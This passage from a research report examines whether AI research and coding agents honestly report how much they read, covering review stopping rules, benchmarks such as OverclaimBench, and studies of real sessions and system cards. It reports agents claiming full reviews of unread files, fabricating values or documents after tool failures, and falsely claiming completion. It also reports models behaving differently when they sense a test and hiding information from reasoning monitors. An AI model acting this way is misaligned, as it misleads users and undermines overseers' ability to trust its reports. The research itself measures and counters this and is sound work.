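If the search found 50 relevant records, the sample contains none and the target is 95%, *K* is 3. To be 95% confident that the 10,000 records don't include three or more relevant ones, the checker would have to read about 6,300 and find none. If the search found 2,000, *K* is 106, and a sample of 300 with no relevant records is enough. Sampling therefore takes little reading when relevant records are plentiful, but a narrow question can require reading most of the records.

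Estimating recall precisely, instead of only setting a lower limit, also requires reading many more documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) gives the example of a random sample that needs to contain about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of documents are relevant, that means reading about 38,500.

A small check can still be worth reporting if the paper describes it accurately. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, rechecked 50 randomly chosen records that it had not selected and found none eligible. It states that this "does not establish perfect recall". By the same arithmetic as above, up to about 6% of the unselected records could have been eligible.

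Checking a sample of the rejected studies can show whether the screener wrongly excluded any, but not whether the search missed any, because a study that no query retrieved isn't among the rejects. The person or model reading the sample must also be a better judge than the original screener, so an agent shouldn't check its own rejects.

### Rules for deciding when to stop

Before research agents existed, human reviewers already had to decide when to stop reading records. Many review programs rank unread records by predicted relevance and update the ranking as reviewers judge more of them. Relevant records tend to come early, so reviewers would like to stop before the end of the list, but they don't know how many relevant ones remain.

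Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026), in *When to stop reviewing*, tested three common rules in 35,000 simulated screenings of five datasets. None was reliable.

- One rule uses an initial sample to estimate how many relevant studies exist, and stops when the reviewer has found that many. It worked in only 2% of simulations. In about 40% the estimate was too high, so the reviewer would have kept looking for studies that weren't there, and in the rest it was too low.
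- Another stops after a long run of irrelevant records. The run that would have been long enough averaged 2% of the records in one dataset and 31% in another.
- The simplest stops after a fixed share of the list. The last relevant study appeared, on average, after 2.9% of the records in one dataset and 76.9% in another.

More sophisticated rules often fail too. In *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026) tested 15 methods on 81 datasets, and only the statistical test described above reliably met its recall target. Müller-Hansen, who co-invented that test, also worked on the comparison. The test meets its target partly because it stops late. In its original evaluation, it saved an average of 17% of the work.

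Repke and colleagues noticed that searches often stop turning up relevant studies for a while and then find more, which causes many stopping rules to end the search too soon. One possible reason is that the ranking favors one kind of relevant study and takes time to reach another. Something similar could easily happen to a research agent whose queries all use the phrase "night shift". Its results would soon become repetitive, and it could conclude that it had covered the literature when it had found only the studies that phrase retrieves.

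These rules also require a fixed list of records, which an agent searching the web doesn't have. It could apply the statistical test to the results it retrieved, but the test would cover only those results. To check for papers it missed, it would need a different search route, such as following citations, and even that would give only a lower limit on the number missed.

Reviewers often don't say what rule they used to decide when to stop screening. Of 96 published reviews that let software exclude records automatically, 57 gave no stopping rule, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*. A reader who doesn't know why screening stopped can't tell whether the review was likely to reach 95% recall, the usual benchmark in this field.

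### When reading everything is unnecessary

Many useful searches don't need to find everything. In legal disputes, a party may have to hand over a stated share of the relevant documents. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) points out that a litigant who must produce 80% gains nothing from producing 90%. Each extra point of recall also requires reviewing more documents than the last, because the remaining relevant ones are further apart in the ranking.

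In medicine, a search may be used to estimate an average effect. *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* therefore judges early stopping by whether the combined estimate stays accurate, as well as by recall. Large trials usually carry the most weight in such an estimate, so missing mainly small ones may distort it less than the recall figure suggests. Missing them could still seriously distort the findings if the question concerns a rare side effect or a group of patients studied only in small trials.

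The recall a search needs also depends on the question. One sound study is enough to show that somebody has tested a treatment in pregnant women, but concluding that nobody has requires a search with high recall.

A search can find some documents without a model reading them. For example, a program can find most governing-law clauses in contracts by searching for their standard wording. On the MExAS collection of contract clauses, the Codex agents reached about 91% recall, the same as Opus 5.5, although they received most of the text for only about half the clauses. An agent that works this way can accurately say that it searched every clause, but not that it read them all.

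A rapid review may stop simply because time or money has run out. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* accepts this if the reviewers explain why they stopped and assess the risk that they missed something. A research agent could explain why it stopped in one sentence, such as "I stopped at the 60-minute limit with 140 search results unopened." It would also need to sample those 140 results to assess the risk, or admit that it doesn't know what they contain.

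## Experiments that compare an agent's account with its log

An agent that stops early can report how much it left unread, and researchers can test whether it does. They give it a fixed, known number of files to review, record everything its tools return, and compare that record with its final report. The task should be feasible, so that a broken tool or a lack of room can't explain why the agent skipped files. As with any overclaim, neither the agent's reasons for a false account nor the quality of the rest of its work matters.

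### Five reviews that an agent could finish

Smyth and colleagues used this design for OverclaimBench. In each of its five scenarios, an agent has to write a short brief on a collection of files in which the researchers planted defects.

| Scenario | Task | Files | Approximate tokens | Planted defects |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Security audit | Identify the main risks in a billing service's code | 100 | 17,000 | 4 |
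| Infrastructure review | Assess the security of a cloud configuration | 100 | 54,000 | 1 |
| Release check | Decide whether a payments service is ready to ship | 221 | 100,000 | 4 |
| Proof review | Vet a set of mathematical proofs | 240 | 381,000 | 3 |
| Sprint planning | Turn a software team's backlog into a plan | 519 | 133,000 | 3 |

The test covered eight proprietary models, each in its developer's own command-line program, and four open-weight models in Claude Code. The largest collection would fill 76% of the smallest proprietary model's context window. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. The prompts were neutral and included a request to explain how the agent had scoped the review.

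A program then worked out which files each agent had seen. Let *U* be the set of lines in a file that appear in no other file in the collection, and *R* the set of lines that tools returned to the agent or its subagents. The file counts as touched if the two sets share at least one line:

$$U \cap R \neq \varnothing$$

This rule is lenient. A keyword search that prints one distinctive line from a long file counts, though a filename in a directory listing doesn't.

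If an agent touched every file, the run automatically received the label "all files touched". Otherwise, a judge model (Claude Opus 4.8) compared the agent's final report with the list of untouched files and labelled the run an admission, an omission or an overclaim. It chose "overclaim" only if the agent claimed a full reading of files, had never touched at least one of them, and gave no qualification that excused the gap.

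In one extreme overclaim, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 files in a proof review in full, when it had accessed only one. Omissions can be harder to spot. In a release check, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it left out that it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't put its text in the model's context.

### What the agents reported

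Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. Of these incomplete runs, 52.8% contained an overclaim and 27.5% an omission, making 80.4% misleading. Agents admitted the gap in the other 19.6%. The table gives the number of runs with each label, out of 100 per model (40 for Gemini).

| Model | All files touched | Admission | Omission | Overclaim | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
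|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
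| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |

Grok-4.6 overclaimed in 8 of its 82 incomplete runs and left the gap undisclosed in another 54. A test that counted only explicit falsehoods would miss those 54 runs and make Grok-4.6 look like the most honest model by far. In its own incomplete runs, Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or falsely claimed a full review.

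The lenient rule also misses some shallow reading. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the distinctive lines. In one of the proof reviews, GPT-5.6-sol reported having read all 240 proofs when it had received only 57% of the lines. OverclaimBench doesn't count that as an overclaim, although many users would. Runs that read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that read nearly all of it, so overclaims did not come mainly from agents that had overlooked a file or two.

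Agents can describe partial work well. In one proof review, Claude Opus 5 wrote, "I read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line", and gave the count for each folder: all 29 proofs in one, 40 of 153 in another and 5 of 58 in the third. It also described its more superficial checks on the whole collection, and said the main gap in its findings was the 113 unread proofs in the largest folder.

The statement is useful because it gives both the amount read and the total, separates close reading from lighter checks, and identifies what remains, so a user would know which folder to read next. The numbers add up, as they should in a PRISMA flow diagram, and according to the log, the agent did open all 74 proofs. The agent missed one of the three planted defects, so the warning was justified.

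The same model was not always this candid, so one honest report is weak evidence that the next will be honest. In one release check, Opus 5 touched 167 of 221 files and said it had read about 100 in full and searched the rest for particular problems. In another run of the same scenario, it claimed to have read all 221, "not a sample", but had touched only 175.

### Coverage, honesty and missed defects

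The planted defects show how a false claim of completeness can harm the user. Before running any agents, Smyth and colleagues listed every line needed to identify each defect. They also checked that a model could find the defect when given only the relevant files, and that it stopped reporting the defect after they repaired it.

| Label of the run | Defects missed | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| All files touched | 342 of 1,055 | 32.4% |
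| Omission | 273 of 650 | 42.0% |
| Overclaim | 720 of 1,237 | 58.2% |
| Admission | 367 of 478 | 76.8% |

Runs in which the agent overclaimed its coverage missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of runs that touched every file. Most of the misses happened because the agents never received the relevant text. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had received all the necessary lines and 1.8% when any were missing. The false claim didn't cause the misses, but it gave the user a reason to stop looking for defects.

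The agents that admitted gaps missed the most defects, so honesty about scope doesn't show that an agent was thorough. They missed the most partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were especially hard to detect. The scenario affects the other rows too, so the table can't isolate the effect of each kind of report. Still, a user who wants the defects found needs good coverage as well as an honest account of it.

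Reading the text isn't always enough either. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to certify one proof that had a defective step. When the model wrongly certified it, it restated the step in its correct form, apparently reproducing the familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given. It also claimed that every step had a justification, although the defective step alone had none.

A separate experiment tested whether dividing the work would help. Six Claude and GPT models each completed 100 runs in which they had to use subagents and 100 in which they couldn't.

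| Measure | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. That is right about the incomplete reviews: when a review with subagents had a gap, the final report hardly ever disclosed it. But a user would still have received fewer misleading reports overall with subagents, about 183 in 600 runs compared with 276 without.

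One plausible reason is that the lead agent relies on its subagents' accounts of their own work. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgment that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Within each of the two model families, capability had no clear effect on how often an incomplete review was misleading.

### How far the results generalise

Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to make thorough review difficult. They used large collections and spread the evidence for some defects across several files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce overclaims. The 80.4% figure therefore applies to demanding reviews, and estimating how often agents mislead users in general requires evidence from real use.

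The researchers refined the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which could have biased the results against that model. Opus 5 still had the lowest misleading rate, so this bias can't explain its position. There are only five scenarios, and the results varied a great deal between them. To keep the files out of training data, the researchers plan to share them only with vetted researchers. Others can build a similar test, but they need approval to repeat this one exactly.

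Using a model as judge is less of a concern here because a program decides which reviews are incomplete, and the judge only has to interpret the final report. When Smyth and colleagues had the judge label each incomplete run eight times, it gave the same answer every time in 91.1% of cases. Most of the disagreements were between overclaim and omission, which doesn't affect the combined misleading rate. But the judge may misunderstand a certain kind of sentence all eight times, so its consistency doesn't show that its labels are accurate.

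Judges agree much less on broader questions. In *K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on real scientific requests, three judges could apply any of 16 labels to each run, including one for overclaiming. At least one judge applied that label to 54.4% of runs, but all three applied it to only 12.9%, so the measured rate of overclaiming depends heavily on how the judgments are combined. The judge in OverclaimBench has a much firmer basis for its decision because it has a list of untouched files.

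These findings may not carry over from files to web research. An agent with a folder can list its contents and know how much it has left to read, whereas a research agent must decide which pages are worth opening. It also gets search snippets, which make it easy to cite a page without opening it. Singha Roy and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 with web search opened 34 of the 1,458 documents it cited, or 2%. It opened no pages for 44 of its 65 reports. They didn't check whether the agent claimed in its reports to have opened more, so these figures show the opportunity for overclaims but not how common they are.

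*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a web research run in which an agent had to identify an essay from a set of clues. The agent gave the right title but falsely reported that it had independently verified that the essay matched all the clues. Many of the study's automated checkers found no error in the run, apparently because the answer was correct.

The wording of the request may also matter. OverclaimBench asked agents to describe their scope, and many described it falsely. Zhang and colleagues gave the Codex agents they tested no such instruction, and those agents usually didn't mention their gaps. The two tests used different tasks and models, so comparing them can't show how much the instruction affected the agents' accounts. But the false descriptions in OverclaimBench show that asking an agent what it read doesn't replace checking.

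### When a tool fails

Some experiments make the task impossible on purpose, so that the only honest response is to report a problem. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks of this kind. They define deception by comparing how successful the task looks from the final report *R* and from the full record of the run τ:

$$\Phi(R, g) > \Phi(\tau, g)$$

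Here *g* is the user's goal, and Φ is 1 if the evidence indicates success and 0 if it doesn't. The condition holds only when the report indicates success and the record indicates failure. This definition of "deception" doesn't require intent either. It is narrower than the one in OverclaimBench, where an agent can overclaim even if it completes the task.

| What the researchers did | What they counted | Average across models |
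|---|---|---:|
| Disabled the tools for reading the file | Agent didn't report the failure | 62.5% |
| Supplied a file without the necessary information | Agent didn't report the problem | 76.4% |
| Made the file unreadable and put a similar one beside it | Agent used the other file without disclosing it | 53.6% |
| Asked for a download but provided no download tool | Agent didn't report the failure | 72.1% |
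| Asked for a download of a document that didn't exist | Agent didn't report the failure | 60.7% |

In one run, an agent couldn't find the dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner, but gave a specific number and a plausible explanation for it. Agents sometimes wrote a fake version of a document they had failed to download. Across all models, they did this and gave no hint of it in 45.0% of the tasks where the document didn't exist. GPT-5 always reported the failure in those tasks, but it failed to report a broken file reader in 62.5% of cases.

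These rates partly reflect how the researchers wrote the tasks. Many instructions required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice among several options, which left no obvious place to report a problem. When Guo and colleagues removed the format requirement for three models, the share of unreported failures fell from 88–95% to 48–73%. In another test on the same models, they added an instruction not to guess and to report anything unusual, and the rate of deceptive responses fell from 64–83% to 25–50%. The rate fell by more than half for two of the three models, though Guo and colleagues describe the benefit of such instructions as limited in their abstract.

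The models in that study are also old. Newer experiments suggest that agents' honesty depends a lot on how clearly the software signals a failure. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents stated a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. When the tool's response explicitly marked the failure, the agents reported it honestly. Adding a sentence to the prompt, which named a failure state, cut dishonest responses to about a tenth.

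*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports similar results. Between 6% and 26% of runs with a fault ended in a confident fabrication, and the type of fault mattered more than the model. Agents tended to report the failure honestly when access was refused outright, but fabricated in up to 38% of cases when the fault returned partial data. This is worrying for research agents because a harness may truncate a long page without any notice to the model.

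Clear signals probably aren't a complete solution. The broken tools in Guo and colleagues' experiment returned error messages, and agents still often didn't report them. The fixed answer formats and older models may account for some of the difference. In OverclaimBench, agents stopped reading early and misreported how much they had read. Nothing had failed, so there was no error message to prompt them to be honest.

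An agent can also misrepresent its work before starting it. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) describes an assistant that agreed to open 50 files one at a time and then summarised them all in a single batch. Models followed instructions about how to read files in at most 4% of cases, but compliance rose from 0% to 75% when Shin removed the tools that let them delegate the work. The same models kept audit trails as instructed 97% of the time. An agent's promise to read each file is therefore poor evidence that it will, but restricting its tools can make it more likely to do so.

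### False claims of completion

Researchers have also tested agents' claims to have completed tasks other than reading. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) had 14 models handle 47 simulated cases in which a patient needed help getting care, such as obtaining a walker through insurance. Reviewers judged whether each closing summary claimed that the case was complete, without knowing which model had written it or how well the run had gone.

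Of 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from runs that had missed at least one required outcome. Claude Opus 5's claims were correct 88% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5's 30%. Vasudevan and colleagues excluded from the calculation another 34% of all the summaries, which mixed finished and unfinished work. The first two reviewers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.48), and other reviewers settled the disagreements.

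These false claims aren't necessarily overclaims. BABA-Bench compares the summary with what happened in the simulation, so an agent could describe every step accurately and still be wrong about whether those steps were enough. Similarly, a research agent could report its searches truthfully but have missed important studies.

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to build or improve other AI agents, then compared each model's final report with its actions, the files it delivered and the feedback it received. They used a stricter standard, counting a report as unsupported only if these records contradicted it; poor performance in later tests was not enough. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program had produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

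The records contradicted nine (22.5%) of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. By the same arithmetic as for a clean sample of rejected studies, a true error rate of up to about 13% in the second group would still be consistent with finding none. The agents the models built could also misreport their work. In one group of tasks that required models to add features to existing agents, 13 of the 33 delivered agents reported outcomes that their own logs or data contradicted.

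## False accounts of work seen in deployed systems

Outside testers noticed AI systems inventing work before researchers built benchmarks to measure it. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published a study of a pre-release version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Over more than 1,000 conversations, o3 repeatedly said that it had run code when it hadn't, and it also claimed to have a laptop. When challenged, it often invented a justification instead of withdrawing the claim.

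The study is now mainly of historical interest because o3 is several generations old. Transluce was looking for such failures, so the conversations also can't show how often ordinary users encountered them. Estimating that requires records of people doing their own work.

### What developers complain about

Most of the available records come from programming, where some developers publish logs of their sessions with AI agents. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Two experts checked 200 of the resulting 16,118 episodes and judged 93% genuine.

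In 22.6% of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. An agent might say its tests had passed or an upload had worked, and the developer's next message would show otherwise. The only more common complaints were that the agent had broken an explicit instruction and that it had misunderstood the request.

The 22.6% is a share of complaints, not of sessions or reports, so it leaves out every false claim that the developer believed or quietly worked around. Across all kinds of complaint, agents corrected the problem unprompted in only 3% of the 1,504 episodes with a resolution in the log. The method partly explains this low figure, since an agent that corrects itself early gives the developer nothing to object to.

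Tang and colleagues report that false self-reports made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026. The overall rate of complaints fell over the same period, so the growing share doesn't show that false self-reports became more common. Some of the growth may reflect a shift towards command-line agents, for which false self-reports made up 26.7% of complaints, compared with 20.4% for agents inside code editors. The increase was not statistically significant within either group.

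### What the false reports got wrong

Yang and colleagues looked more closely at 1,221 of these complaints about self-reports. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported, and compared each claim with the log. This left 339 claims that they could classify, some in more than one category.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
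|---|---:|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent said a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, when it had 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent presented one possible cause of silent audio as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent called a new version of a service healthy on the strength of a check on the old one |

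Only 13 claims (3.8%) were wrong about whether or when an action had happened, or what it had changed. More often, the agent had done real work but overstated the result. One agent tested a plugin's startup using a stand-in for its host program and assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that an accurate report would have given the test result and added that startup in the real program "remains to be checked".

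Invented actions may be more common among the false claims that nobody noticed. A developer soon finds out that a feature doesn't work, but has to read the log to discover that the agent never ran a test it reported.

To estimate how often reports contain false or unsupported claims, Yang and colleagues also examined 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions, whether or not anyone had complained. They found at least one such claim in 162 reports (37.2%), and two or more in 100. The sessions come from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, so the rate could differ inside companies. One researcher labelled the reports and another verified the labels, which is a weaker check than having two people label them independently.

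Yang and colleagues used the same reports to test FaithDetector, a checker they built on GPT-6 Astra. It compares each claim in a report with the log, using the patterns in the table as a guide. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers just asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 59.7%, and 78.8% of its alarms were correct. FaithDetector can be too strict. It flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a certain file because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards, even though the command normally creates it.

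### How much of the work a report describes

A report can contain no false claims and still tell the reader little about the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied this in 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, the public collection that Yang and colleagues also used. They matched the claims in each final report to the actions in the log, such as reading a file or running a command. Their measure of omission is the share of actions that no claim refers to:

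$$\text{omission} = 1 - \frac{\text{logged actions that a claim refers to}}{\text{all logged actions}}$$

The mean was 0.906, so the average report mentioned about one action in eleven. In OverclaimBench, "omission" instead means a failure to disclose unread files.

An honest report can still get a high score here. The median session had 59 actions and the median report contained four claims, each of which could match only one action. Even an accurate report of that length would score at least 1 − 4/59, or 0.93, and few users want a summary that lists 59 actions.

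Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a model each report and asked it to reconstruct the types of action in the log. Its mean score was 0.20 out of 1, but naming four of 59 actions correctly would earn only 0.13, so this result also mostly reflects how short the reports are. It still confirms that a reader can't work out from a typical report how the agent did the job. An unusually thin report isn't much of a warning sign either, since omission was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

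Some of the claims were plainly false. One agent wrote "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files for text and never run them. Another said it had created a pull request, which is a proposal to merge code changes, but it had issued no command to create one.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge the claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model agreed with them on only 56% of these and accepted 37 claims that they rejected. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the resulting estimate that 35.3% of claims lacked support. FaithDetector did much better at a similar job, which suggests that the choice of model and instructions matters a lot, although the two tests used different samples and standards.

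Agents often state a plan before they start, and the study compared these plans with the agents' logs and reports. When an agent followed its plan, its report tended to match the log. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead (a correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions). The comparison is coarse, because it reduces every plan, log and report to a sequence of six types of action, and it doesn't show that the reports were false. But if a research agent had the same tendency, its plan to search PubMed and read every cohort study in full could reappear in its final report as an account of what it did.

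### What carries over to literature surveys

All three studies are about code, and they are not independent. Yang and colleagues started from labels that Tang and colleagues had produced, and all three teams used sessions from SWE-chat. One product, Claude Code, accounts for 82.9% of the sessions in the SWE-chat release that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed.

The most common error probably also occurs in surveys of evidence. An agent that reads three abstracts and then describes "the published literature" makes much the same mistake as the agent that tested its plugin against a stand-in. The method of checking claims against a log applies to surveys too.

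The rates are much less likely to carry over to research agents. A coding agent's report consists mostly of claims about its work, whereas an answer about diabetes may contain only one or two. Developers also complain when they run broken code and it fails. Users get no such signal when a research agent hasn't read a paper, so a study of their complaints could find very few false accounts even if they were common.

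AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* gives an anecdotal example from another kind of work. A group of AI agents, told to reduce global poverty as much as they could, emailed charities about a tool for checking eligibility for benefits. Only one charity answered, and it explicitly turned them down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning, not in a report to a user, that the charity had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach". This shows how a failure can start to look like a partial success before the agent reports anything. A research agent could give a similarly favorable account of a search that found nothing useful.

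### What developers measure

AI companies publish the results of their own safety tests in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model receives a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI counts how often the model's final message fails to acknowledge this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge it ten times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also counts misleading statements about programming work, such as false reports of completed actions or checks, and Sol's rate was four times Astra's.

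These are large improvements, although a ratio doesn't show how often Astra still fails. OpenAI picked the programming tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage dishonesty in its products. Users of those products should therefore see lower rates.

OpenAI also simulated how Astra and Sol would handle 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. An automated monitor flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.6% of Astra's tasks, compared with 19.5% of Sol's. It flagged Astra less often for deception and concealed uncertainty, among other categories, but more often for searching for credentials, such as passwords.

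A developer's tests can also give a far lower rate than an outside test of the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports both kinds of test. To predict how GPT-5.5 would behave, OpenAI took coding sessions from its own staff, had the model write a new final turn for each, and used an automated monitor to grade any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave the model an impossible programming task. The table also includes GPT-5.6 Sol, which both OpenAI and Smyth and colleagues tested.

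| Model | Test | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's replayed staff sessions | Misbehaviour at severity 3 | 0.01% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's impossible task | False claim to have completed it | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's replayed staff sessions | Misbehaviour at severity 3 or above | 0.135% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's replayed staff sessions | Misbehaviour at severity 1 or 2 | 19.5% |
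| GPT-5.6 Sol | OverclaimBench | Misleading report on an incomplete review | 56% of all runs |

The gap is partly due to the choice of tasks. Agents can finish many everyday tasks, which leaves them no failure to admit, but an honest report on an impossible task always has to admit one. OverclaimBench falls between these cases because its reviews were long but feasible.

The tests also count different things. OpenAI reserves severity 3 for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. It lists overstating success as an example of misbehaviour that is usually low-severity. In principle, half of an agent's reports could falsely claim that it had read everything without much effect on the severity 3 rate. The share of tasks with milder flags, 19.5%, is more relevant, but it covers many kinds of misbehaviour,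 so we can't tell from it how many reports were false.

The verdicts also rest on different evidence. OpenAI's monitor judged GPT-5.6 Sol largely by its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers, which may never mention a file that the model skipped. In OverclaimBench, a program determined which files had reached the model. OpenAI's rates for severe cases help a company judge whether an agent is likely to do serious damage, but they are little help in deciding whether to believe an agent that claims to have read every document.

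Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of OpenAI's simulated tasks, and in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how much the model reasoned. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

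### Whether false accounts are lies

People who agree that an agent's account is false can still disagree about whether the agent lied. The case for calling it deception is strongest when the model had access to the truth and its honesty changed with the stakes. Apollo gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, and it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained that inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, it falsified labels in none of 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 expected at the earlier rate. The model could evidently do the task without falsifying labels. When asked follow-up questions, it also sometimes repeated false claims to a human or withheld a correction. Repeating a false claim when questioned is hard to explain as carelessness, though the drop in falsified labels may simply mean that the explanation about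 harm made the model more careful.

Deception is a poor explanation for claims that nobody would believe, such as o3's claim to have used a laptop. A model trying to mislead a user would presumably choose something more plausible.

Others see false accounts as a habit that training rewards. A grader that can't tell whether the model did the work may give a high score to any report that makes the work sound finished. The model then learns to write such reports, even if it has no aim of misleading readers. Tang and colleagues suggest that current training may favour working code and signs of completion because honest reporting is harder to measure. Yang and colleagues cite a related case in Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what an agent's tools will return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from AI judges without making the predictions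 more accurate.

This explanation fits the fact that most of the false claims in coding reports overstated success. But that pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the claims all came from complaints, and users have little reason to complain about an agent that understates its work.

The model may also be filling in what a human author would say. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people who describe their research have usually done it. If a model says it spent a weekend reading documents that it processed in under a minute, the claim is unlikely to fool anyone or earn a better score, but a person with the same assignment might truthfully have written it. This explanation also fits the laptop example.

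Imitation is a particularly plausible explanation for false search claims in literature surveys. Published reviews routinely name the databases their authors searched, so a model that imitates them may claim to have searched databases whether or not it did. The explanation is less convincing when an agent reports success just after receiving an error message.

These explanations are compatible, and different cases probably have different causes. A model could learn the sentence "I searched PubMed" from human writing and then use it more often because graders like it. The studies of real sessions can't settle which explanations are correct. Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause for nearly half of the false self-reports, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say that their results do not show intent.

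The choice of remedy depends partly on why models give false accounts of their work. If they are imitating human authors, telling them which tools they have and asking them to state what they didn't do should help. The experiments in which clearer error messages made agents more honest are consistent with this. If training rewards the appearance of success, instructions don't address the cause, and developers also need graders that compare the model's report with the log.

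If models deceive deliberately, their admissions become less useful. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains models to report when they have broken instructions or taken shortcuts. It could work well on a bad habit, but a model that wanted to hide something might also leave it out of the confession. Monitoring the model's reasoning would then matter more, but this is becoming less dependable too. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. Comparing the report with the log works whether a false account comes from habit or deliberate deception.

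## A record that would let someone else check the claim

Comparing an agent's report with its log works only if the log holds the right information and the agent could not have changed it. Few research systems publish a log. Of 24 autonomous research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% released their code, but only 38% released the execution traces or random seeds needed to reproduce a run. If an agent searches the web, its code alone does little to help a checker, because running it again would bring back different pages.

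### What the record has to hold

Each part of a survey claim needs its own entries in the run record. In this table, "software" means the harness can log the field without asking the model.

| Part of the claim | What to record | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Exact query, engine or database, and settings such as location | Software |
| Search | Time, and any error | Software |
| Search | Results returned, in order | Software |
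| Selection | Which results the agent opened and which it left | Software |
| Selection | Why it dropped a result | The model |
| Selection | Why the search stopped | Software if the agent hit a limit, otherwise the model |
| Reading | Text that reached the model from each source, as a saved copy or a fingerprint | Software |
| Reading | Reading depth | Software, if it knows how long the whole source is |
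| Reading | Which model received the text, and what the harness later removed | Software |
| Synthesis | Passage behind each claim | The model picks it; software can confirm that it exists |
| Synthesis | Passages that point the other way | The model, or a separate checker that searches the saved text |

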